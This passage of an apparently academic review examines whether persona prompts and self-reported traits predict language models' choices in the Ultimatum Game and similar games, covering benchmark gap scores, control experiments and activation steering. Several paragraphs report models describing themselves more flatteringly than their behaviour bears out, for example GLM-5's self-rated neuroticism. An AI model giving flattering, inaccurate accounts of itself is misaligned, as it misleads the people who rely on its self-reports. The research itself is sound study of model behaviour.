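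The game, like each role, needs a new conversation because a model that has just agreed with "I forgive people easily" may accept €8 to stay consistent. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a task before giving them the task. For sycophancy, stated intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 within one conversation but at −0.07 across separate ones. The models stated similar intentions either way, but their behaviour changed, which suggests that the questionnaire acted as an instruction when it was in the same conversation. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between their answers and their behaviour in separate conversations.

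How closely a model's answers about itself match its behaviour also depends on the kind of question. Within one conversation, answers to questions about the task itself correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in three of the four tasks. Correlations for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) reached 0.07 at most. However, a task-specific question for the Ultimatum Game, such as "Would you refuse a fifth of the money?", is almost the same as asking for a minimum acceptable offer. Agreement between the two would therefore show that the model answers consistently in two formats, not that a trait predicts its choice.

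### Agreeable and open responders

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave personality-prompted models both a questionnaire and the Ultimatum Game. A later revision of the paper covers seven models in the game, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models played only the responder, with $10 at stake. Each persona prompt set agreeableness or openness at one of nine levels, using adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". The researchers ran every combination of level and offer 50 times.

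On a 300-item questionnaire, the models' scores consistently followed the assigned trait levels. In the game, all seven models tended to accept offers more often with more agreeable personas and less often with more open ones. In every model except GPT-4, though, acceptance moved against the overall trend at some steps up the scale.

Zakazov and colleagues count the openness result as a failure because people who score high on openness accept unfair offers more often. For this game, they base that claim on a 2007 doctoral dissertation by Pranjal Mehta, though they also cite a review that links both traits to prosocial behaviour in bargaining games. The result shows that the model didn't behave like people, but it doesn't show that the persona failed to predict the choice. Being curious and imaginative doesn't obviously make someone more or less likely to accept an offer of $2. Self-reported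 openness rose with the assigned level while acceptance fell, so a tester who knew that the relationship was the reverse of the human one could still use the questionnaire to predict the choice.

The same distinction applies to their other experiment, a text version of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The model played a teacher, and an experimenter ordered it to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 50 runs at the lowest and highest levels of agreeableness and conscientiousness. In a human version of the experiment, people who scored higher on either trait gave stronger shocks. But in the models, conscientiousness had no significant effect, and more agreeable personas led to weaker shocks. GPT-4o stopped at shock level 5.5 on average with the most agreeable persona, compared with 29.4 without a persona and 33.9 with the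 least agreeable one.

The agreeable persona had a very large effect on GPT-4o, so Zakazov and colleagues' conclusion that the models failed to act in line with their assigned personalities is too strong for that trait. An agreeable teacher might want to please the experimenter or to spare the learner. People apparently lean towards pleasing the experimenter, while the agreeable models' responses often included apologies to the learner and concern for their well-being. Both are reasonable ways to play an agreeable character, just as a fair responder might either accept or refuse a low offer.

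### Traits a model reports by default

*The Personality Illusion*, published in September 2025, tested whether self-reported traits predict behaviour when the tester assigns no particular character. Its 12 models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen, completed questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation. They also did tasks adapted from psychology:

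- a card game that measures risk-taking
- a word-association test for social bias
- factual questions with confidence ratings, as a measure of honesty
- moral dilemmas in which the user disagrees with the model's first answer, as a measure of sycophancy.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The results for individual models count every link, significant or not. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of links and was the only model clearly better than chance. GPT-4o matched it in 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%.

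One objection is that this design gives self-reports little to predict. Each model answered under three general system prompts, three temperatures and three repeated runs, so its trait scores varied mostly because of wording and random sampling, whereas studies of people compare different personalities. Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this by giving their models 30 varied personas. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they did not create a link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lacked one.

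Another approach is to compare models with one another. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism and then make 17 choices between a selfish and a generous option. One choice, a two-option Dictator Game, was whether to split $10 evenly or give it all to one side. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose more generously, with a correlation of 0.36. With only 24 models, the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.66, so the true link could be absent or quite strong. The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend, and a model can make very different offers when it advises a user than when it plays for itself.

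Andric puts more weight on a different result, that the models "claimed" 77.5% altruism but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage, and a model with that rating wouldn't necessarily choose the generous option in 77.5% of a given set of scenarios. Scenarios in which the generous option was easier to choose would have closed the gap for the same models.

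Even when a self-report predicts behaviour, it may contain nothing specific to the model that gives it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour was only 0.04, or 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the same models saw those questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Asking the models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering.

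As a simple control in the Ultimatum Game, the tester can ask the model how often it would accept an offer of €8 out of €40, and separately how often a capable AI assistant would. If both answers predict the model's choices equally well, the self-report reflects general knowledge about AI assistants.

### A score for the gap

*ActTraitBench*, published in May 2026 by Yang, Miao and colleagues, measures the difference between self-report and behaviour on a common scale. None of its 11 tasks is the Ultimatum Game. In each task, the model chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates how strongly the number and explanation express a trait, from 1 to 5, so the rating depends partly on how the model justifies its choice. Yang and colleagues then adjust the ratings to match the spread of human questionnaire scores.

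Yang and colleagues also gave the tasks to people in China, 94 for most tasks and 47 for two. In every task they kept, people's ratings correlated with their questionnaire scores, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. Over three rounds of testing, they revised or replaced tasks that showed no significant correlation, so luck may have inflated some of the remaining correlations.

Let *S* be a model's questionnaire score for one of the Big Five traits and *C* its score from the tasks. The gap is the average of

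(*S* − *C*)²

over the five traits, calculated separately for each of three runs and then averaged. Squaring makes one large mismatch count for more than several small ones. People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Of the 14 models tested, 11 had larger gaps, up to 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5.

The human gap and the largest model gaps have different causes. On average, people's questionnaire and task scores differed by less than 0.2 points on every trait. Those differences alone would produce a gap of only about 0.01, so nearly all of the human gap must come from individuals whose task scores were higher or lower than their questionnaire scores. GLM-5's gap of 1.79 comes almost entirely from consistent differences between the two. For example, its neuroticism score was 1.08 on the questionnaire, close to the lowest possible,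 but 3.39 on the tasks. This looks more like a flattering self-description than random inconsistency, and a tester could partly correct for it.

A small gap isn't always a good result. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, had the lowest gap, at 0.189. Its questionnaire scores were all between 3.00 and 3.17, and most of its task scores were also near 3, the middle of the scale. A model that answered 3 to everything would have a gap of zero without showing any personality. A model that rated itself 4.8 on agreeableness and scored 4.0 on the tasks would have a gap of 0.64 on that trait, even though it was clearly agreeable on both measures.

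Yang and colleagues told each model to be high or low on a trait, with target scores of 4 and 2, and measured how far its scores were from the target. A model that always answered 3 would miss both targets by 1 point. Qwen3-1.7B missed by an average of 0.94 points in the questionnaire and 0.92 in the tasks, so the personas seem to have barely affected it.

Twelve of the 14 models came closer to the target in their self-reports than in their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, missed by 0.31 points in the questionnaire and 0.54 in the tasks. For a few of the 12, the difference was tiny, such as 0.655 against 0.659 for DeepSeek-V3. The targets are somewhat arbitrary, because a model told to be highly agreeable would miss by a full point if it scored 5, even though it had followed the persona. Reporting how far each score moves between the high and low personas would avoid this problem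 and keep models that stay near the midpoint from looking misleadingly good.

### Making the model recall its persona

Yang and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with a prompt that makes the model answer three questions before it chooses: what its personality traits and their levels are, which of those traits the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. The gap narrowed in 12 of the 13 models with results for both conditions, and the average gap fell from 1.13 to 0.89. In Qwen3-8B, it widened by about a quarter. Each comparison comes from a single pair of runs, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

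The prompt doesn't name a choice, so it supplies the answer less directly than "refuse anything less than a third" would. But its last question is a request for consistency, which is what the gap measures. If a responder with an unforgiving persona writes, "I am unforgiving, this is an unfair offer, so I should punish it," rejection follows almost automatically. The model has worked out the choice itself, but only after following an instruction to derive one from its character.

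A comparison with other prompts on seven models helps to explain the improvement:

| Prompt | Average reduction in the gap |
|---|---:|
| All three questions | 0.416 |
| Simple reminder of the persona | 0.330 |
| General self-reflection | 0.141 |
| Socratic questioning | −0.003 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | −0.064 |
| Without stating the traits | 0.049 |
| Without identifying the relevant traits | 0.134 |
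| Without planning a consistent action | 0.079 |

A simple reminder achieved about four-fifths of the full improvement, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly widened the gap. Much of the benefit seems to come from repeating the persona just before the choice, not from extra thinking. The reminder worked without mentioning consistency, which is evidence that the longer prompt does more than reveal what the test rewards. Oddly, dropping any one of the three questions left a smaller improvement than the reminder alone, but there were too few runs to establish how much each question contributes.

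A reminder may help less in the Ultimatum Game, because the persona usually appears only a few lines above the question. Judging by their justifications, the responders that Ferraz and colleagues tested had not lost track of it.

Someone building a simulated character has good reason to use the recall prompt if it makes the character more consistent. A tester who wants to know whether a persona prompt predicts choices on its own should run the game with and without the recall prompt and report the results separately. Testing a persona with no bearing on money, such as a very tidy person, would also help. If the recall prompt changes that persona's offers, some of the prompt's effect comes from the added text and not from the character.

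### People's self-reports are weak predictors too

Psychologists can reply to these studies that people's questionnaire answers don't predict their behaviour well either. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) cites average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same thing, such as self-control, empathy or attitudes to risk.

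The first of their two reasons is that many tasks are unreliable, so the same person gets different scores on different occasions. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.3, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.9 and the task's is 0.3, the observed correlation will be only about 0.16.

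Unreliable measurement is a less convincing explanation for a mismatch between self-description and choices in economic games, because people choose fairly consistently when they play the same game again. It is even less convincing for a language model, because a tester can run the game hundreds of times with different wordings and average the choices.

The other reason is that questionnaires and tasks measure different things. A questionnaire covers how someone usually behaves across many situations, while a task presents one unusual situation with strict rules. Even behaviour in one economic game only partly predicts behaviour in another. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.40.

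This reply explains why so few of the links in *The Personality Illusion* were significant, but not why almost half of the significant ones ran in the opposite direction to the human results. It also doesn't fully account for a model that describes itself as extremely agreeable under one persona and extremely disagreeable under another but behaves the same under both, because those personas differ from each other far more than most people do.

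There is some evidence that self-reports and choices also depend on different processes inside a model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of internal change to four small open models. Changes based on descriptions of traits altered the models' self-reports of risk-taking but not the risks they took, while changes based on the models' own choices mostly did the reverse.

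## Telling a persona's effect from imitation of human norms

Suppose a model offers €8 out of €40 when told to be selfish and €20 when told to be fair. As a responder, it accepts €8 under the selfish persona and rejects it under the fair one. Every choice suits the persona, but the model may have learned these choices from texts about the Ultimatum Game instead of working them out. To tell the difference, a tester can change the game so that the persona's best choice differs from the familiar one.

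### Four explanations for the same choices

If the persona guides the model's choices in general, those choices should change when the payoffs give the character a reason to change, and stay the same when only the story changes. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found some evidence of this. They told GPT-4 to be cunning and to humiliate its opponent, and it won more often than an ordinary GPT-4 in three games: a resource trade, a price negotiation and an Ultimatum Game with several turns. But the prompt also told the model to get more than its opponent, so the model didn't have to infer that goal from the character.

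The model may instead repeat how people usually play, in which case it would offer 40% to 50% and accept most offers under any persona. Such imitation can't explain a persona effect, but it could explain why one is missing, as in the models that accept €8 whatever their persona.

The model may also repeat what texts say about selfish players. Textbooks describe a selfish proposer who offers as little as possible and a selfish responder who accepts anything above zero. A model that had learned this description could play both roles perfectly in the standard game without being able to apply selfishness to an unfamiliar one. Testing for that ability requires a different game, such as one in which a selfish responder should turn down half the money, which the textbook responder would accept.

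Finally, the model may follow a hint, such as the example answer in the proposer prompt that Ferraz and colleagues used. The persona can also be a hint if the model treats it as a sign of what the tester wants. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, illustrate this with a model that concludes a gamble is worth taking, then declines it because the user wants the model to show fear. A tester can easily remove an example answer but can't remove the persona, because the test needs one.

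More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, a persona might guide the offers a model makes, while habit determines which offers it accepts.

### Whether role-play differs from imitation

One view is that a persona's effect is not really different from imitation. Everything a model knows about selfish people comes from its training, mostly from text that people wrote, so any selfish choice it makes is a kind of imitation. An actor playing a miser also draws on misers they have seen or read about. If the model keeps making choices that suit its persona in new games, those choices are just as predictable even if we call them imitation.

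The opposing view is that it matters what the model imitates. A model can repeat the result of a famous experiment just by recognising the experiment, but to imitate a kind of person it has to work out what that person would want in the situation. These two kinds of imitation can produce the same offer in the standard game and opposite choices in a modified one.

For a persona test, the second view is more useful because it leads to testable predictions. It doesn't require the model to have motives of its own. A tester can't determine from the model's choices alone how it makes them, though evidence from its internal activity may help.

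Even consistent role-play may follow a stereotype. Tak and colleagues found that prompts describing an emotion tended to move a model's choices in the same direction as in people, but often much too far. Fear makes people gamble less, but one model told to feel mild fear never gambled. They suggest that such prompts lead a model to apply a popular theory of how emotions affect choices. A selfish persona could work the same way, producing predictable choices that are more extreme than those of selfish people. That would be a problem for simulating people, but not for testing whether the prompt predicts the choice.

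### Evidence that models know the game

Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4 every whole-number offer from 0 to 10 out of 10 units, 20 times each. It accepted nearly every offer above zero, and the name "Ultimatum Game" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. The researchers suspected it had memorised the rule that a rational responder accepts any positive amount.

In a version of the game with an added turn, Player 1 made a proposal, Player 2 replied with another, and Player 1 could only accept or reject it. A player who cares only about money should still accept anything above zero. GPT-4 had followed this rule in the standard game, but now it accepted less often as the offer got smaller. However, Player 1 had started with all the money and had already made a proposal, so a low counter-offer may have seemed less fair than the same offer in the standard game. The experiment also used a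 model from 2023, so it is more useful as an example of how to test for memorisation than as evidence about current models.

GPT-4 seemed to reproduce what game theorists recommend, but Tak and colleagues suspect that models reproduce what people do. They offered models every whole-dollar amount below half of sums from $5 to $15. Most of the models rejected unfair offers more often when steered towards sadness or disgust, as people feeling those emotions had in earlier studies. They suggest that this similarity may arise because the game and the effects of emotion on it are so widely described.

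They did not test that explanation with a disguised game, and another of their results counts against a simple version of it. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. This endowment effect is also very well known, but every model tested showed the reverse, so training on text about a human tendency is evidently not enough to make a model reproduce it. Qwen3-4B's average selling price for everyday objects, for instance, was $5.17, while its average buying price was $7.89.

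*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that language models divide the money more fairly than people do in both the Ultimatum Game and the Dictator Game. This is another reason to doubt that the models simply copy people, since a model that copied the full range of human offers would not be fairer than people are. But a model might have learned a simplified account, such as "people usually offer half", and repeating that would also make it look fairer than real proposers.

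Models may have learned both the theory and the experimental results, so disguising the game could make their choices more or less like people's. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses replacing the usual options with a choice between yellow and blue. The idea is that a model that doesn't recognise the game will rely less on game theory and behave more like a person. But if the model had been repeating human results, the disguise could make it less human-like.

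The clearest results on disguise come from the prisoner's dilemma. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the named game, then disguises it in stages. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time as long as the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. All four models played inconsistently when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". One model cooperated 2% of the time in the named game and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. Each condition had only a few runs, and part of the change may be a reaction to the inviting word "Cooperate". Still, a persona effect measured only with the familiar labels might disappear without them.

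### Controls and their expected results

A control can confirm a result but change its explanation. In one of Bin Tareaf's experiments, groups of models that had all seen the possible names in the same order seemed to agree on a shared name without negotiating. When each model saw a different order, most groups still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Much of the apparent ease of agreement had therefore come from the shared order.

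The table shows what a tester should expect from five controls for the Ultimatum Game. The selfish persona cares only about money. The fair persona prefers equal shares and refuses unfair ones. The last column describes a model that ignores its persona and imitates how people usually play. The sum to be split is always €40.

| Control | Selfish persona | Fair persona | Usual human play |
|---|---|---|---|
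| New story, same payoffs, offer of €8 | Accepts | Rejects | May change if the model no longer recognises the game |
| Rejecting pays €28, offer of €20 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Random device chooses an offer of €8 | Accepts | Rejects if it dislikes inequality, accepts if it only punishes bad intentions | Accepts more often than if a person had chosen it |
| Custom is to give €28, and nobody can refuse | Gives nothing | Gives €28 if it judges fairness by custom | Usually gives €20 or less |
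| Own offer compared with own minimum | Offer is at least as high | Offer is at least as high | Offer is usually at least as high |

Each control also needs its own no-persona baseline, to show how much the new game changes choices by itself.

### A new story with the same payoffs

The simplest disguise replaces the division of money with an everyday situation:

> You and another courier can earn €40 for a joint delivery. The company will pay only if you both sign the same form today. The other courier has filled it in so that you get €8 and they get €32. You cannot change the form, and you will not work together again. Do you sign it?

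A selfish persona should sign and a fair one should refuse, as in the standard game. If the selfish persona lowers average offers by 20 percentage points in the standard game and by 18 in the disguised one, its effect probably doesn't depend on recognising the experiment. If offers fall by only 2 points in the disguised game, the effect probably does depend on recognising it.

The story should avoid words such as "proposer", "split" and "fair". Even then, it could still affect the model's choices for reasons other than making the game harder to recognise. For example, the couriers have earned their money, and people are less generous with money they have earned. In Bin Tareaf's tests, changes to what the prompt told the models, such as moral language or a persona, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. A new story adds information,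 so a change in behaviour under a single new story can't show whether recognition was the cause. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also tests moral language as a separate condition.

Using many stories for the game helps tell a persona's effect from imitation of human norms. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, which uses 40 versions of each game, has a suitable method for comparing choices across them. It fits a simple statistical model that predicts an LLM's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then uses it to predict the choices in a version left out. It compares those predictions with those of a statistical model fitted directly to the left-out version. Across seven games, choices in some versions were often a poor guide to choices in another. Predictions across versions were better on average, though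 not in every case, when the LLMs were asked to reason step by step, and they were better for DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons first, than for the other LLMs.

A tester could use the same method with personas by checking whether the persona effect in 39 stories predicts the effect in the fortieth. The original study did not use personas, so its results show only that testing a single version is not enough.

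The tester should also check whether the model recognises the disguised game. Bin Tareaf asks the model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions, and also runs a condition in which the prompt names the experiment. The second check is more informative, because a model might recognise the game when asked without having thought of it while playing. If naming the game changes the persona effect, the model's knowledge of the game is influencing its choices.

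### A game in which rejecting pays more

A stronger control changes the payoffs so that the familiar choice no longer suits the character. In *Take it or leave it for something better?* (Nelissen, van Someren and Zeelenberg, 2009), students received an offer of half of €10. Accepting gave each player €5, while rejecting gave the responder €7 and the proposer nothing. The responders knew the proposer was unaware of the €7, so they had no reason to think the offer should have taken it into account.

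Of the 80 responders, 55% accepted and so gave up €2. Acceptance depended on social value orientation. Of those who preferred equal or shared gains, 67% accepted, compared with 37% of those who put their own gains first. This trait has almost no correlation with acceptance in the standard game, so the changed payoffs show a difference between selfish and fair responders that doesn't appear with the usual payoffs.

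To use this game with a €40 sum, the tester offers €20 and makes rejection worth €28. A selfish persona should reject. For a fair persona, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives acceptance a utility of 20, because the shares are equal. Rejecting leaves the responder €28 ahead, which is worth

28 − 28β,

where β is the dislike of being ahead. The persona should therefore accept if β is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. A persona that shares equally out of preference has β above 0.5, so it should accept.

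Running both the selfish and the fair persona is essential. A model that repeats the usual result accepts an equal split under either persona, and so does one that has only learned that selfish responders accept any offer of money. A model that always picks the larger number rejects the split under either persona. Only a model that applies the persona to the new payoffs should reject the split when selfish and accept it when fair.

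Nelissen and colleagues also varied what the proposer received after a rejection. When the proposer still received 10% of the amount offered, 83% of responders accepted the equal split. When the proposer received 90% of it, 52% did. Varying this payoff makes a good follow-up test. If the proposer in the €40 game still gets €18 after a rejection, rejecting is worth 28 − 0.6 × 10 = 22 to a fair persona with β = 0.6, and accepting is worth 20, so the persona should now reject the same equal split that it accepted before.

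The human percentages are only a rough benchmark, because the participants were mostly female students in the Netherlands and acceptance varied between studies. The 83% acceptance rate is much higher than the 55% in the first study, even though the proposer's payoff after a rejection rose only from nothing to 50 cents. In another study, 47% accepted when rejecting paid €7 and 53% when it paid €9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

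Bin Tareaf gave models a similar game without testing personas in it. Responders received 40 points out of 100 if they rejected an offer, so one who wanted the most points should have rejected offers below 40 and accepted higher ones. Each model saw the same range of offers in this game and in the standard one. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no clear minimum in either game. Another had a clear minimum only in this game, and set it where people usually do in the standard game.

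The only model that succeeded was also the only one trained to reason before answering, and Bin Tareaf had turned off the optional reasoning in the Qwen3 models. All twelve models were small, so larger models that reason first may do much better. A tester should therefore let a model reason in this control before concluding that it can't follow the payoffs.

### An offer that nobody chose

Blount found that people accept lower offers from a random device than from a person. For a model, the prompt can state that a random device chose the division, that the other person had no say in it, and that this person will still receive the remaining €32.

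A selfish persona should accept €8 whether a person or a random device chose the offer. A fair persona who dislikes unequal outcomes should reject it in both cases, while one who wants to punish unkindness should reject it only if a person chose it. A tester can write both fair personas, and if the random device raises acceptance under each of them, the model may be repeating the human result instead of following the character.

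A random device is a better choice than "a computer" because people now disagree about what a computer's offer means. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept low offers from a computer than from a person. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found the opposite. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI system than from a person, and Dvorak and colleagues found that people set higher minimums when a language model made the offer. This may be because people see a modern AI system as responsible for its offer, or as acting for somebody who is. If so, a prompt that says only "a computer offers you €8" leaves unclear whether anyone meant to be unfair.

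### A community with different customs

Average offers differ between societies, so a model that always treats half as fair may be following a Western norm rather than its persona. A tester can check this by describing a community with a different custom. An invented community is better than a real one, because the model may have read how the Machiguenga or the whale hunters of Lamalera played this game.

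Suppose that, by custom, anyone who receives money from outside the community passes on 70% of it. If the other player cannot refuse, a selfish persona should still keep the whole €40. A fair persona that judges fairness by custom should give €28. One that believes in equal shares everywhere should give €20, so the persona prompt has to specify the kind of fairness. The other player must be unable to refuse because a selfish proposer who feared rejection might also give €28.

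The custom also gives a responder who judges fairness by it a reason to reject an offer of €20, even though that is an equal split. A selfish responder should accept the offer. In most experiments, people rarely reject half the money, so a rejection would be hard to explain as imitation of familiar results.

The weakness of this control is that a model may give €28 simply because the prompt mentions the 70% custom. The selfish persona provides a check. If the model also gives €28 under that persona when nobody can refuse, it is following the stated custom and not the character.

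Changing the language of the prompt is a less reliable way to change the norm. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models bargained in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one set of prompts, the second player's earnings differed significantly between languages, though the first player's did not. This might reflect different norms or a weaker grasp of one of the languages. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by describing the custom in the same language as the baseline.

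### Comparing offers with minimums

The last control uses the standard game and compares a persona's choices as proposer and responder. A fair persona that offers €12 but refuses anything below €16 would reject its own offer. These choices don't fit a character who applies one standard to everyone, though each might look reasonable on its own.

The offers people make seem to be related to the offers they accept. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Çelen and colleagues in which responders were more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves. In a 2019 study by Candelo and colleagues, people who made higher offers also set higher minimums for what they would accept.

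Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe explain this with a utility function that gives a weight κ, from 0 to 1, to the question "What if everyone did as I do?" Someone who offers €12 but accepts no less than €16 would earn nothing against a copy of themselves, because each would reject the other's offer. The larger κ is, the more this lowers the plan's utility, and above a certain κ the player never offers less than the minimum they would accept.

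Their theory makes different predictions for different characters:

- A selfish player makes the offer that earns the most money on average and accepts anything.
- A player who dislikes being behind but has κ = 0 makes the same offer as the selfish player but sets a minimum above zero. With a strong enough dislike, that minimum is higher than the offer.
- A player with κ above zero and no dislike of being behind offers more than the selfish player and still accepts anything.

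Preferences estimated from 96 participants in an earlier experiment place 91 of them in the group whose offer is at least as high as their minimum and the other five in a group whose offer equals it. None belong in the group that would reject its own offer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same estimates predict minimums so low that almost any offer would meet them. The predicted minimums average only about 3% of the sum, far below the 33% that Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed.

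For a persona test, failing this check is more informative than passing it. A selfish persona should pass easily because the minimum it accepts is close to zero, and a fair one should pass because it offers half. But a model can also pass without a persona. In Araujo and Uhlig's baseline experiment, each of the six models had an average offer above its average minimum.

A spiteful persona can make an offer that it would itself reject and still be in character, since in either role it wants the other player to have less. This probably happened in the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues. At the highest level of selfishness, models offered €8 in 83% of runs and rejected it in 25%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one model must have sometimes offered €8 and sometimes rejected it. The persona at that level may be spiteful, so this is not necessarily a mistake.

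The offer and the minimum need separate conversations here too.

### Whether human norms are the right standard for a machine

Whether a model plays like people matters when it simulates a human population, but not in a persona test. If a model bargains for a user, the relevant norm is what people think such a model should do, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

Niszczota and Antoniou measured that norm in two experiments. Participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected choice matched the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of more than they reflect private opinions.

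In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom judged how appropriate each whole-pound division of £10 was in the Dictator Game. The dictator was either a person or a language model acting for a person. Participants judged an equal split most appropriate for both, but they judged eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when the model made them, including every division that favoured the person it acted for. The largest difference was about 0.21, for giving away £4.

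The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the Ultimatum Game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a person rejecting the offer and a language model rejecting it on the person's behalf. They rated rejecting a low offer as no more appropriate when a model had made it than when a person had. But they rated rejecting an offer of more than half as more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17, when a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model that gives away too much of its user's money.

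These results support using similar norms for human and machine responders, at least in these two countries, although a small difference between the norms could have gone undetected. The results also concern what people consider appropriate, which may differ from how they act. The 2025 studies of actual play found that people treated low offers from AI systems more harshly than low offers from people.

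It matters a great deal whose money a proposer is offering. When Llama 3.3 played for itself, it offered another AI nearly everything, which is far from normal human play but costs no person anything. The same offer on a user's behalf would give away nearly all of the user's money. A model told "You are selfish" while bargaining for a user could reasonably put either its own interests or the user's first, so the tester can't predict an offer unless the prompt says whose interests the character is selfish about.

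## Changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt

A persona prompt can hint at what the tester wants. Steering removes that hint by leaving the persona out of the prompt and changing the model's internal activations while it chooses. If one such change raises both the model's offers and the lowest offer it accepts, the two choices probably have something in common inside the model, rather than being memorised separately.

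### How steering works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token and passes it on. The last layer's list for a token determines the probability of each possible next token. *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) describes this process for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

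To find a direction for generosity, a researcher can run the model on generous and selfish text, average the numbers for each, and subtract the selfish average from the generous one. Let *v* be the result and *h* the model's numbers at some layer. Steering replaces *h* with

*h* + α*v*,

where the researcher chooses α (which has nothing to do with the α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula). A positive α makes the model's activity more like its activity on generous text, and a negative α makes it more like its activity on selfish text. The prompt and the model's parameters stay the same.

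Researchers can also find a direction with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict, for example, whether the model will accept an offer from the numbers that make up its internal activity. The weights the probe learns form a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to recognisable topics, and a researcher can strengthen or weaken them one at a time.

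All of these methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can use them only on open models.

### Steering responders

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* tested Llama 3.3 70B only as a responder. Forty agents, all runs of the same model, each accepted or rejected offers of a share of 100 units of game money. The table shows roughly what size of offer they began to accept.

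| Condition | Lowest offer usually accepted |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | just over 30% |
| Altruistic persona prompt | 10% |
| Six worked examples in the prompt, all rejecting | 40% |
| Six worked examples in the prompt, all accepting | 10% |
| Steering with a probe, at various strengths | 30% to 60% |

The persona prompt had a large effect on this model. It lowered the model's acceptance threshold from above 20% to below 20%, so it would turn most rejections of a 20% offer into acceptances. A tester who offered only 40% would have seen no effect.

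The researchers also strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". They plot the resulting acceptance rates but state no threshold. The label is tentative because another language model, Claude, wrote it after examining text that activated the feature.

Strengthening the feature was bound to make it the most active one during the game, though the paper treats this result as confirmation that steering worked. More interestingly, the most active features under the altruistic prompt resembled those at baseline more than those under steering, so the prompt may have lowered the threshold without relying much on this feature.

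The probe gave the finest control, but whether it represents altruism is doubtful. The researchers trained it on the Ultimatum Game itself, labelling acceptances "high altruism" and rejections "low altruism". Because the model accepts high offers and rejects low ones, a probe could predict these labels by detecting the size of the offer. The probe also uses the model's activity at the end of the prompt, so it could be detecting that the next word will be "Accept".

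At the strongest settings, the model's minimum acceptable offer was 60%, so it rejected an equal split. A player who only dislikes inequality, as Fehr and Schmidt define it, would accept an equal split. A very spiteful player would reject it, but so would a model steered towards the word "Reject". The probe's scores are also puzzling, because acceptances scored higher than rejections, yet the average score rose as steering raised this minimum. Using the same direction in the Dictator Game would be a good check, because a direction for altruism should change how much the model gives, while a direction for accepting offers should not.

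### One direction for both roles

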